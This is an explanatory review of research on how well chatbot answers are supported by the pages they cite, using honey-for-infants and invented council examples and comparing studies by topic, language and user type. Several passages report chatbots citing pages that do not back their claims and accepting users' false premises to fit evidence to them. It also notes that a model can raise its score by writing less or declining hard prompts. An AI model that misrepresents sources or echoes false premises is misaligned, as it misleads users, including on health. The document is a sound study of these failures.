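# How the factual grounding of chatbot answers varies with the subject and the user

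## Accuracy, support from sources and quality of sources

AI chatbots are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a language model, a system that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. The most widely used chatbots can also search the web before they answer and cite pages, usually with links, to support what they say. The answer may still be false, the cited pages may not support it, and the pages themselves may be unreliable. How often each problem occurs varies with the subject of the question, and can also vary with who asks it and how they word it.

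Many people now rely on such answers. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that in February 2026, 42% of US adults used chatbots to search for information, 20% to get medical advice and 13% to get news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 9% of respondents across 27 markets used chatbots for news, while 4% always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original story. By their own account, roughly half or more of these news users do not often open the sources.

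### From question to cited answer

Suppose a parent asks an assistant with web search, "Can I give honey to my eight-month-old?" According to Google's documentation for developers who build on its Gemini models, the model first determines whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it writes and runs one or more search queries, perhaps "honey infants safe age". It then uses the passages that seem relevant to write a reply with citations to web pages. Researchers use "retrieval" to mean the step in which an assistant searches for and selects documents before it answers.

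An assistant may answer without searching, even when search is enabled. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave to real users in March and April 2025. The logs showed no page visits for 34% of answers from Google's Gemini and 24% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The logs may have missed some visits, and newer models have since replaced these systems, so the figures are better evidence that assistants sometimes skip the search than of how often they do so today.

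Without a search, a chatbot answers from what the model learned in training. The answer may still be correct. Advice about honey and babies is old and widely published, so the training text probably contains it many times. Training is a much less reliable source for recent events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. On the North American stories, models with search on chose the right option 89–97% of the time, compared with 51–61% with search off and 20% expected from random guessing among five options. An answer given without a search also leaves the reader with no page to check.

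If the assistant does search, its queries may repeat a false assumption in the user's question. A parent who asks how much honey an eight-month-old should have has assumed that some amount is safe, and a search for amounts will tend to return pages that assume the same. Suzgun and colleagues saw a similar problem with news questions that contained a false premise. The chatbots often accepted the user's version of events and gathered evidence to fit it.

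Retrieval was the main source of error in that study. Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,497 wrong answers by cause. Searches that found nothing relevant enough accounted for 38.8% of the errors. Another 32.7% came from pages on the right topic with different details, such as a figure for crude oil imports when the question was about total imports. In the honey example, such a page would recommend a spoonful of honey for a cough but be written about older children. All three models chose the same cause in only 54.5% of cases, so the exact shares are uncertain, but these two causes together far outweigh the rest.

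Which pages a chatbot cites seems to depend more on the company that makes it than on the particular model. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared ten models from five companies and found that the company accounted for 96% of the variation in how suitable the cited sources were. Using a larger model from the same company made little difference.

A model that has the right page can still misread it, drop a qualifier and report a proposed law as an enacted one, or override the page with its own prior information. These errors were rarer in the news study, where overridden evidence caused 8.2% of the wrong answers, misreading 3.3% and mishandled qualifiers 1.5%. They still matter for the honey question, because the safe answer depends entirely on one qualifier, the age of the child.

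The assistant attaches citations last, and the citations the reader sees can differ from what the assistant did. In the early-2025 logs, Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten relevant pages per answer and cited five. Seo and colleagues found that between 2.1% and 15.5% of a model's citations pointed to pages that no longer opened.

A cited page may support a statement that the model produced from memory. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the page supports the statement and the model relied on the page to produce it. One way to test for reliance is to alter the relevant information in the page and see whether the model's statement, or the process behind it, changes. A reader can check for support by opening the link but cannot test for reliance. The measures below cover only support.

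### One health question, four answers

Accuracy is whether an answer is true, whatever it cites. Groundedness is the share of an answer's factual claims that its cited sources support. Source credibility is how reliable the cited outlet or document is according to a stated rating. For example, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) took most of its ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades the reliability of news outlets and covers about 8,000 web domains.

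The honey question shows how accuracy, support from sources and quality of sources can vary independently. Health agencies advise against giving honey to babies under 12 months because it can carry bacterial spores that cause infant botulism, a rare but dangerous illness. Here are four invented replies, each reduced to one claim with one citation.

| Reply | Cited page | Accurate? | Grounded? | Credible source? |
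|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, wait until 12 months." | A health agency's page on infant botulism, which gives that age | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "No, wait until 12 months." | The same agency's page on vaccines, which never mentions honey | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Yes, from six months." | A honey seller's blog, which recommends honey from six months | No | Yes | No |
| "Yes, from six months." | The agency's page on infant botulism, which gives 12 months | No | No | Yes |

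The two replies that advise waiting score the same on accuracy, although one cites a vaccine page that doesn't support the advice. If groundedness is the only test, the honey seller's advice scores as well as the properly sourced reply because both match their cited sources. Source credibility alone is also inadequate, since the fourth reply would score well despite contradicting the excellent page it cites.

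Vykopal and colleagues combine the last two measures into one, credible groundedness, which counts only the claims that a credible source supports. This excludes the honey seller, but it cannot replace accuracy, because ratings usually apply to a whole outlet, and a reliable outlet can host a page that is out of date or that answers a slightly different question. The oil-import error is of the second kind, since the figure may match a reputable page exactly and still be wrong for the question. Accuracy cannot replace the other two measures either. Testers can score it only where they already have the right answer, and it does not show whether a reader could have confirmed the claim from the links provided.

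Credibility also depends on what the page is used for. A personal blog may be a good source for a cooking question but a poor one for a medical question. Seo and colleagues therefore rate how well the type of source fits the field of the question, which they call suitability.

Their data give a separate rate for each fault. They collected models' answers to 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities (public question-and-answer sites) and checked 761,495 citations. In 30.6% of these, the answer distorted or invented the content of the source, and 27.1% pointed to a type of source unsuited to the field. The first figure is close to a groundedness failure rate but not identical, because they counted citations, whereas groundedness is measured by claim. They could check only about 60% of the citations the models produced, largely because many pages, especially on forums, blocked their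 software.

Seo and colleagues conclude that the faults are independent. They added a third test, of whether a page's purpose fitted the user's need, and found that 0.42% of citations failed all three, exactly the share that chance would produce. However, the shares of citations that failed only one test imply that about 6.6% were both distorted and unsuitable, compared with the 8.3% that independence would predict, which suggests that these two faults coincide slightly less often than chance would produce. On either reading, about three-quarters of the citations to unsuitable sources passed the check for distortion, so a test of support alone would have accepted them.

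The same split appears between models. OpenAI's GPT-5 drew only 8.0% of its citations from unsuitable sources, but 42.3% of its citations distorted the source. Anthropic's Claude Haiku drew 30.1% of its citations from unsuitable sources, but only 12.3% distorted the source. On one question, about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, so a reader could not have told from the conclusion how well each answer was sourced. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it faithfully. Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs, and 80–100% of those citations failed the check for distortion.

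Counting citations is no substitute for any of this. In the news study, GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its responses and got 85.0% of questions right, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited pages in 84.7% and got 93.7% right. Across the six chatbots, the correlation between citing pages and answering correctly was weak and not statistically significant, though six systems are too few to rule out a real connection.

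An assistant can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the answer is not known. An abstention makes no claim that could be false or need a source, so none of the three measures applies to it naturally. Whether abstaining is a good outcome depends on the question. A parent who asks about honey and gets no answer has missed advice that is easy to find, but "not known" is the best reply to a question about an event that nobody has yet reported. Abstentions can be rare. Vykopal and colleagues recorded 20 refusals in their test of four assistants, and all 20 came from Alibaba's Qwen Chat. Even so, a test that excludes abstentions will overstate the accuracy of an assistant that answers only the easy questions.

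### What an average can hide

A question's subject domain, such as health, science, politics or local news, affects how many web pages are available to answer it. Many agencies publish stable advice about infant feeding, while a town council's decision may appear in one local newspaper or nowhere online.

A user type is a group of users defined by identity, expertise, language, place or belief. It can affect the answer by changing how the question is worded. A paediatric nurse and a first-time parent will word the honey question differently, so the chatbot may run different searches and find different pages. Some tests add a description of the person to the question, and many use scripts or language models instead of real people.

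A single accuracy score can hide large differences between services. The six chatbots in the news study averaged 88.1% accuracy on questions about stories from six regional BBC services. Accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the services, but 79.3% for Hindi. A Hindi speaker relying on the overall average would expect about 12 errors in 100 questions and get about 21.

The chatbots did worse in Hindi than in the other languages partly because of the subjects covered. BBC Hindi carried more local, transport and education stories than the other services, and the chatbots did worse on those subjects in every region. When Suzgun and colleagues compared stories on the same subject, they found that a smaller gap remained. On education stories, for example, Hindi still trailed the other languages.

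Separate averages for subjects and for users can also miss a difference. For example, an assistant might answer questions about drug safety and Turkish municipal news in both English and Turkish, with equal numbers for each combination. In English it gets 90% of the drug questions and 70% of the municipal ones right, and in Turkish these scores are reversed. The average for each subject and each language is 80%, but people who ask about drugs in Turkish get wrong answers three times as often as those who ask in English. Finding this difference requires a score for each combination of subject and user, with enough questions in each to make the score reliable.

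## How grounding is measured, and five topics compared

A chatbot's answer often makes ten or twenty statements, and some may have good support while others have none. Researchers therefore score long answers one claim at a time. Vykopal and colleagues used this method to compare four assistants on five topics and with two kinds of user. Credible sources supported far fewer of the assistants' statements on local topics than on health, while the kind of user made very little difference. However, part of the gap between local topics and health comes from how the researchers rated sources.

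### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Suppose a resident of Eastmere, an invented town, asks why the swimming pool is shut. The assistant replies, with links, "The council closed the pool in March because the roof was unsafe, and it will reopen next year." A language model first splits this reply into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone could check separately. This reply has three: the council closed the pool in March, the unsafe roof was the reason, and the pool will reopen next year. The model leaves out questions, offers of help and anything else that states no fact.

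The model then rewrites each claim so it makes sense on its own. For example, "It will reopen next year" becomes "The Eastmere swimming pool will reopen in 2027." Without the name and the year, neither software nor a person could identify the pages relevant to the claim.

Software then searches for evidence by cutting every cited page into short passages and picking those closest in meaning to the claim. Vykopal and colleagues used passages of 500 characters and kept the five closest matches, so they judged each claim on roughly 400 words of evidence. If the one sentence that supports a claim falls outside those passages, the claim will look unsupported.

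Finally, a language model called the judge model reads the passages and labels the claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A council page that gives 2028 as the reopening date contradicts the third claim, and a page with no date leaves it unverifiable. The label can depend on a single word, as in an example from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), where a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum is cited to a textbook that defines it as an infinite one. Other cases have no clear answer. If the page says only that the council hopes to reopen the pool in 2027, careful readers could disagree about whether it supports "will reopen".

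The researchers must also decide which citation belongs to which claim. ChatGPT's interface for GPT-4o highlighted the text that each link covered. For the other assistants, Vykopal and colleagues inferred the match from the link's position in the answer. They paired any text without a link with every page the answer cited, so a sentence can count as grounded because a page cited elsewhere in the answer supports it. To confirm such a sentence, a reader might have to open all the links, and GPT-5 gave about 20 per answer. *DeepTRACE*, another audit that splits answers into statements, tracks citations and factual support separately, which makes this problem easier to see.

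### From FActScore to VERIFY

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure in *FActScore*. They asked three language models for biographies of 183 people and had human annotators check each fact against Wikipedia. They scored facts instead of sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. An answer's FActScore is the fraction of its atomic facts that are supported, and a model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answered. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Those early-2023 systems are now outdated, but later methods still use the same fraction.

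Min and colleagues stated three assumptions behind the score, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, repeats them:

- Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact.
- Every fact matters equally.
- The sources do not conflict or overlap with each other.

It is reasonable to assume that all claims matter equally and that sources agree when checking biographies against Wikipedia, but much less so for other topics. In an answer about honey for babies, the age limit gets the same weight as a remark about the taste. On the war in Ukraine, two cited pages may contradict each other.

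The score also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate but omits how she regained her place in the line of succession and became queen. A model can raise its score by writing less or declining hard prompts, so they recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts per answer alongside the score.

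*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to requests that people actually send to chatbots, such as travel plans, recipes and medical questions. The answers contain instructions, disclaimers and opinions as well as facts, so the paper's method, VERIFY, keeps only the checkable statements. It makes each one self-contained and searches Google for evidence, refining its queries over five rounds. It also has a third label, "undecidable", for claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes.

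To test VERIFY, two people checked each of 4,467 statements. They agreed on whether the statement was factual in 85.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.57 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect). Because they disagreed on about one statement in seven, their labels can give only a rough idea of how good a judge model is.

VERIFY's scores for whole answers matched human scores more closely than those of three rival methods did. On single claims, though, the rival method Factcheck-GPT was generally more accurate, because it used its own model's knowledge when it found no evidence. Doing that would be a mistake in a test of groundedness, since the cited pages may not support even a well-known fact.

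Vykopal and colleagues changed VERIFY in two main ways. They limited the evidence to the pages that the assistant cited, so that the method tests groundedness instead of accuracy, and they judged each claim separately against credible and non-credible sources. They also set aside "reported claims", such as "posts on social media say that vaccines alter DNA", because an answer that debunks a rumour has to repeat it, and a judge model may mark the repetition as an error.

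The score depends heavily on the method. For the same GPT-4o answers on health, FActScore gave 62%, VERIFY 82% and the new method 85%. For Perplexity's health answers, they gave 13%, 87% and 89%. Vykopal and colleagues say FActScore's values are lower because it includes non-factual text, but only 11% of the units in Perplexity's answers were of that kind, too few to explain a gap of more than 70 points. Scores from different methods therefore should not be ranked together.

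### The formulas and a worked example

Vykopal and colleagues rated sources using grades from Media Bias/Fact Check and categories of their own, which counted government sites and research publications as credible, social media as mixed, and known disinformation sites as low. The Media Bias/Fact Check grade is a weighted combination of failed fact checks (40%), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%), according to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026). A source counts as credible if its grade is "very high", "high" or "mostly factual", and as non-credible if it is "low", "very low" or "satire". Sources with a mixed grade or no grade count as neither.

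Suppose the full answer about the Eastmere pool makes ten verifiable claims and cites five pages: the council's website, a national newspaper with a high grade, a Facebook group, the town's ungraded weekly newspaper, and a website with a low grade. The council and the national newspaper support five of the claims. The weekly newspaper is the only support for two more, and the low-grade website is the only support for one. The judge model labels one claim contradicted and one unverifiable.

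| Measure | Formula | Eastmere answer |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility rate | Credible sources ÷ classified sources | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |
| Non-credibility rate | Non-credible sources ÷ classified sources | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% |
| Groundedness | Claims that any cited source supports ÷ verifiable claims | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| Credible groundedness | Claims that a credible source supports ÷ verifiable claims | 5 ÷ 10 = 50% |
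| Non-credible groundedness | Claims that a non-credible source supports ÷ verifiable claims | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% |

If Media Bias/Fact Check gave the weekly newspaper a high grade, credible groundedness would rise from 50% to 70%, even though the answer and its sources stayed the same.

The first two formulas are ambiguous about sources without a grade. Vykopal and colleagues write that they excluded these sources, but their formula gives them a score of zero, the same as mixed ones. Excluding the weekly newspaper would make the credibility rate 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. The published results suggest that ungraded sources stayed in the calculation. GPT-5's credibility rate was 71.4% and its non-credibility rate 2.0%, which leaves 26.6% in neither group. Social media made up only 4.3% of its citations, and mixed-grade news sites seem unlikely to account for the rest.

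Popular Science reported the 71.4% figure and rightly warned that it does not mean three in ten answers were wrong. Only about one in fifty sources had a low grade, so the figure also does not mean that three in ten sources were bad.

VERIFY also has a "hallucination score", which adds the number of unsupported claims to half the number of undecidable ones and divides the sum by the square root of the number of verifiable claims. The square root limits how much a long answer's many correct statements can lower its score. If the contradicted claim is counted as unsupported, the Eastmere answer scores (1 + 0.5) ÷ √10, or about 0.47.

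### Five topics, four assistants

Vykopal and colleagues chose 100 claims, 20 for each topic, from fact-checking organisations' articles. One health claim is that coughing loudly may help during a heart attack, and one climate claim is that Switzerland pays people to report neighbours who heat their homes above 19°C. Most of the claims are false, but a few are true, including one that Kamala Harris was an original backer of the Green New Deal in 2019. The "local" claims are about particular countries or cities, and include ones about harmful chemicals in a Kenyan brand of milk and the asthma rate in Malta. Few of these local claims resemble the council news in the Eastmere example.

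The researchers put each claim to each assistant in six ways, for a total of 600 conversations per assistant. Three prompts came from a "fact-checker", who wants to know whether the claim is true, and three from a "claim believer", who wants confirmation. They ran the conversations on the assistants' public websites in the second half of 2025, with web search on, using software that clicked and typed like a user. The assistants were ChatGPT with GPT-4o (a 2024 model, included here for historical context), ChatGPT with GPT-5, Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen Chat.

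This table gives credible groundedness, with total groundedness in brackets, as percentages.

| | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 83.9 (84.6) | 82.3 (86.3) | 86.9 (89.2) | 80.8 (77.3) |
| US politics | 81.3 (86.5) | 79.9 (86.5) | 86.2 (87.0) | 77.3 (76.6) |
| Climate change | 78.0 (84.6) | 75.1 (85.0) | 82.0 (87.5) | 73.5 (73.5) |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 77.5 (83.3) | 76.3 (82.0) | 83.4 (85.1) | 74.6 (73.4) |
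| Local | 65.6 (74.7) | 63.9 (82.7) | 66.8 (81.2) | 52.8 (69.6) |
| Fact-checker | 78.1 (83.2) | 76.6 (84.3) | 80.4 (86.1) | 72.9 (73.5) |
| Claim believer | 76.4 (82.3) | 74.4 (84.8) | 81.7 (86.0) | 70.4 (74.6) |

Every assistant did worst on local claims, and the other four topics were much closer together. Credible groundedness was lower on local claims than on health by 18 points for both ChatGPT models, 20 for Perplexity and 28 for Qwen Chat. Topic mattered more than assistant. Perplexity, the best of the four overall, scored lower on local claims than Qwen Chat, the worst, did on health.

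Sources with low grades were rare, averaging 0.7% to 2.3% of an assistant's citations. But ChatGPT cites many pages per answer, so 14% of GPT-4o conversations and 15% of GPT-5 conversations included at least one disinformation source, compared with about 4% for Perplexity and Qwen Chat. The war in Ukraine accounted for 129 of the 337 citations to such sources, and about three-quarters of the 129 were to Russian propaganda outlets. The low-grade site that GPT-5 cited most often was the Russian foreign ministry's, which is a poor source for events in Ukraine but an appropriate one for the ministry's own statements.

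Qwen Chat seldom cited low-grade sources, but in answers that cited at least one, these sources supported around 60% of the claims.

Professional fact-checkers had already written about the claim in every one of these questions. Fact-checking sites made up 16% to 35% of each assistant's citations. Groundedness may well be lower for questions that no fact-checker has covered.

### How much of the local gap comes from missing ratings

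If any cited page counts as support, not just credible ones, the drop in grounding from health to local claims shrinks to between 4 and 10 points. For GPT-5, it shrinks from 18 points to 4, and local answers become slightly better grounded than answers about the war. For Perplexity, cited pages supported 81.2% of local claims, while credible pages supported 66.8%. Low-grade pages supported none, so the other 14 points must come from pages with a mixed grade or no grade.

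The published scores treat mixed and ungraded pages alike, so it is impossible to tell how many of those pages were mediocre and how many came from good outlets that nobody had rated. Other studies suggest that missing ratings are common. When *The Rise of AI Search* matched search results against Media Bias/Fact Check's list of more than 9,200 outlets, only 20.8% of ordinary results and 18.7% of the references in Google's AI Overviews had a rating. The extra categories that Vykopal and colleagues added must have raised their coverage, but unevenly. PubMed, the index of medical research, was among the ten most cited sites for all four assistants and falls into a category that counts as credible, while a Maltese or Kenyan newspaper has no such category and needs its own rating.

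NewsGuard, a company that also rates news sites, leaves similar gaps. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on Twitter/X, found that NewsGuard's ratings concentrate on North America and Western Europe, and that the most shared unrated sites included genuine news outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (2025) found that most search results had no NewsGuard rating and that rated sites were more popular than unrated ones. A local newspaper is likely to be far from the rater's home market and little read, so it may have no rating.

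Outlets that do have a rating may not all be treated equally. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) reports a mean score of 3.1 for NATO countries and 2.0 for the others. The difference could reflect weaker journalism, harsher grading or both, and we can't tell which from the averages alone.

Even so, some of the local gap is probably real. Vykopal and colleagues also scored the same answers with VERIFY, which uses no outlet ratings and was designed to find its own evidence on the web. By that measure, scores fell from health to local claims by 12 points for GPT-4o, 8 for GPT-5 and Perplexity, and 5 for Qwen Chat. These falls are similar to those in total groundedness. The results suggest that an assistant's statements about local claims are somewhat harder to support than those about health, and that roughly half or more of the headline gap reflects how the study classed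 the sources.

The small number of claims adds uncertainty. Each claim makes up 5% of its topic's average, so if the answers about one claim had no credible support, instead of the usual 80%, the topic's score would fall by 4 points. Four or five such claims would be enough to produce the fall seen for ChatGPT and Perplexity. The published margins of error for local claims are about 5 to 6 points either way, but the true margins are wider if the calculation treated the six conversations about each claim as independent, because conversations about the same claim tend to have similar results.

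Differences between subjects may also reflect differences in language. All the prompts were in English, while much of the reporting on a Warsaw museum or Bulgarian students is in Polish or Bulgarian. The assistant may miss those pages when asked in English, and if it does cite them, the judge model has to compare an English claim with a passage in another language. A fair test of local claims would also include each question in the local language.

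For Qwen Chat, the table shows higher credible groundedness than total groundedness on health (80.8% against 77.3%), US politics and the war. This should be impossible, because both formulas divide by all verifiable claims, and a claim supported by a credible cited page is also supported by a cited page. The most likely explanation is that the judge model ran separately for each class of source. With only the credible pages to choose from, the software may have picked different passages, and the judge may have found support it had missed before. The excess is at most 3.5 points, far too small to explain the local gap, but differences of two or three points between the two measures mean very little.

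### Errors by the judge model

A judge model can be wrong about many single claims and still give an accurate average score if its errors cancel out. In 2023, Min and colleagues compared two automatic judges with human labels. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately, but most of its mistakes were accepting facts that Wikipedia did not support. With retrieved passages to read, it overestimated the scores of two of the three models by 5 to 7 points. A method built on a much smaller model was worse on individual facts but came within 1.4 points of the human score for the same two models, because it wrongly rejected some facts and wrongly accepted others.

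Newer judges show the same pattern. In *LLMpedia* (2026), which tested encyclopedia articles written by language models, a person reviewed 99 of a judge's verdicts, 33 each of "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient evidence". The person labelled 37 claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 insufficient evidence. "Refuted" was the least reliable label, because the judge and the person often disagreed about whether a page contradicted a claim or just didn't mention it. This disagreement affects any figure for how often chatbots contradict their sources, but not groundedness, which counts only supported claims.

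Agreement between a model judge and people can be high when the categories are clear. Seo and colleagues checked their judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, against three people on 200 examples for each of five classification tasks and found kappas between 0.79 and 0.88.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that taking a majority vote among several judges does not solve the problem, because each judge has its own threshold for how much support is enough and there is no correct answer to check the vote against. Human labels can provide that answer. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, a panel of six models labeled 624 pairs of claims and citations, and a person reviewed the decisions and settled every split vote.

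Reference labels can also make a judge look worse than it is. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested whether judges could spot answers that had adopted a planted false claim. Reviewers examined 25 cases in which a judge had flagged an answer that avoided the planted claim. In 22 cases, the judge had found a real error other than the planted claim. Two of the remaining cases were labelling mistakes, and one was unclear.

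Vykopal and colleagues used a single judge, a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and considered human checking infeasible at their scale. They relied instead on earlier tests of VERIFY, which used an older Llama model and evidence from web searches. Errors that were equally common across topics would shift all the scores but leave the comparison between topics roughly intact. The comparison would be less reliable if the judge erred more on some topics than others, which seems most likely for the local claims because they have foreign-language sources. Having people label about 50 claims per topic would give a first indication of whether this happens.

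### Fact-checkers and claim believers

Compared with the fact-checker prompts, the believer prompts lowered credible groundedness by 1.7 points for GPT-4o, 2.2 for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Qwen Chat, and raised it by 1.3 for Perplexity. All these differences are within the margins of error. GPT-4o had the largest change in low-grade sources, from 1.8% of citations to 2.7%, but those margins overlap too.

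This is weak evidence that a user's beliefs make no difference. The prompts for both roles named the same claim, so a search would tend to find the same fact-checking articles for either. Each assistant cited a fact-checking site in at least 63% of its conversations, and ChatGPT did so in 89%. One of the fact-checker prompts also begins with "Given that" and then the claim, as a believer would phrase it. Each conversation ended after one question, so the user had no chance to insist.

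None of these scores measures whether the assistant agreed with the user. If an assistant went along with a false premise, as Suzgun and colleagues often saw in their news test, that would not necessarily affect its groundedness score.

### GPT-5's thinking mode

In some conversations, GPT-5 switched by itself to a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The researchers could not turn this off, so they compared conversations with and without it. The credibility rate was 85.8% with thinking and 69.8% without, while low-grade sources made up 0.4% of citations with thinking and 2.2% without. Across the five topics, the credibility gap ranged from 10 points on local claims to 22 on climate change.

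Vykopal and colleagues call this an association, and the samples behind it are small. GPT-5's average for each topic combines the conversations with and without thinking, so the size of each group can be calculated from the three published averages. About 58 of the 600 conversations used the thinking mode: 20 on the war, 14 on health, 11 on US politics, 10 on local claims and 3 on climate change, which could all be about the same claim.

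The greater problem is that ChatGPT turned thinking mode on automatically, possibly mainly for claims with a large research literature, where better sources were available anyway. The mix of topics does not explain the gap, since giving the other conversations the same mix leaves their average at about 69%. Differences between the claims within each topic could still explain it. To measure the effect of thinking, researchers would need to ask the same questions with the mode on and off.

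### What SourceBench scores differently

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, graded the cited pages themselves and did not check whether they supported the answer. They put 100 questions to 12 systems, including eight language models, Google Search and three search tools built for AI. The questions came from existing collections on shopping, fact-checking, debates, online forums and multi-step research. A judge model then gave each of 3,996 pages a mark from 1 to 5 on eight scales:

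- relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality, which carry one and a half times the weight of the others
- freshness
- accountability of the author
- transparency about who owns the site
- authority of the domain
- clarity of the layout, including how far advertisements get in the way

A page keeps its marks even if the answer contradicts it.

SourceBench penalizes little-known outlets less than credible groundedness does. Its instructions give a working site with no reputation history 3 out of 5 for authority, while government and university sites get 5 automatically. The Eastmere weekly newspaper would lose two points on that scale but could earn full marks on others by naming its reporters and owners. Under credible groundedness, the same newspaper gets no credit. The drawback of SourceBench is that its marks depend on a judge model's reading of the page instead of a published rating that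 others can inspect.

The judge's marks are approximate. Jin and colleagues tuned the judge on 45 pages that two graduate students had graded, and on those same pages its marks differed from the students' by an average of 0.37 points for factual accuracy and 0.91 for freshness. Errors on new pages could be larger. The systems ranked 8th to 12th all scored between 78.3 and 79.4 out of 100, so their order means little. One author also works for GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

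GPT-5 came first in SourceBench with 89.1, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro came tenth with 78.5. But in the study by Vykopal and colleagues, Perplexity had the highest credibility rate of the four assistants (86.3%) and GPT-5 the lowest. SourceBench's additional scales do not explain this reversal, because GPT-5 also scored higher than Perplexity on domain authority alone (4.7 to 4.2). The type of question does not seem to explain it either, since GPT-5 led by 8 points on the fact-checking questions.

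The treatment of unrated sites may be part of the reason. GPT-5 cited 2,425 different domains in the 600 conversations, and Perplexity cited only 754. An assistant that uses lesser-known sites will cite more unrated ones, which lowers its credibility rate even if the pages are good. The two studies may also have tested different versions of the products.

Jin and colleagues also tested the effect of reasoning in a controlled comparison, which GPT-5's thinking mode did not allow. They ran two DeepSeek models, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without, with each of two search tools. Reasoning raised the source score by about 6 points with Tavily, the tool that ranked last in the main test, and lowered it by about 2 points with GenseeAI's own tool, which already does some reasoning while it searches.

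## Health and science answers

Health had the largest share of claims backed by a credible source among the five topics that Vykopal and colleagues compared. In medicine and much of science, databases such as PubMed index a very large research literature, and public bodies condense it into official guidance, such as the advice on honey for babies. A search on a health question therefore returns many pages from recognised institutions, and an assistant will probably cite some of them even if it selects sources poorly.

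*Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) examined the 615 sources that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro cited when answering 100 questions, which were picked at random from a collection based on search-engine suggestions. More than 75% of the sources came from established institutions, a broad group that includes Wikipedia as well as the Mayo Clinic and Britain's National Health Service.

A page from a recognised source may not support the statement it is cited for. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent who asked Google whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary that appears with the search results, advised keeping the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gives that advice.

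Gaps like this matter because so many people ask chatbots about their health. OpenAI reports that over 230 million people use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week, according to the editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026).

### Medical statements without support

SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, was an early attempt to measure how well the sources chatbots list support their medical answers. For each statement in an answer, it checks whether any listed source supports it. Stanford HAI's article on the first results, *Generating Medical Errors*, covers five models and 1,200 questions. Four of the models often gave web addresses that did not exist. The fifth, GPT-4 with web search, avoided this, but up to 30% of its statements had no support in any source it listed, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

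Those models are now outdated, but Agnoli and colleagues found the same weakness in a current product. Over three days in September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 health questions and received an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. Overviews that cited sources cited 8.5 pages on average, yet the overviews used only 44.4% of the top five ordinary search results for the same questions. They drew more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, while the ordinary results included more government and academic sites. The researchers also scored the pages on six criteria for medical websites, such as whether a page discloses its funding. The ordinary results did better on four, though all the differences were small.

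Support for individual statements was a much bigger problem. The overviews contained 24,060 statements, and the researchers could check about half of them against a cited page. A judge model rated 47.1% of these as supported. People who checked a sample of 100 statements disagreed with the judge on 19, and for 16 of those they found support it had missed. After correcting for such errors, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements, with an uncertainty range of 45.3% to 68.6%.

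The 56.7% excludes factual claims with no citation, which made up another 20.8% of all the statements. Counting them as unsupported would lower the share of factual claims with support to about 40%. That figure may be too low, because a page cited elsewhere in the overview may support some of them. Vykopal and colleagues counted that kind of support, which is one reason their groundedness scores for health were much higher, at 77% to 89%. They also asked about rumours that fact-checkers had already covered, whereas the questions behind the 56.7% figure resemble real medical conversations and average 44 words.

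Health may not explain the low figure. Agnoli and colleagues cite an audit of AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues in which only 11% of claims lacked support, but that audit used simpler, non-medical questions and a different judge model. Within the health questions, support fell only slightly as difficulty rose, from 52.2% for questions needing the least clinical knowledge to 46.3% for those needing the most (both figures are from before the correction).

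Overviews gave no sources for 17.6% of high-risk questions, a group that includes possible emergencies, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones. Question length accounts for part of the difference. Among short questions, overviews without sources were rarer and less concentrated in the high-risk group.

### What HealthBench measures

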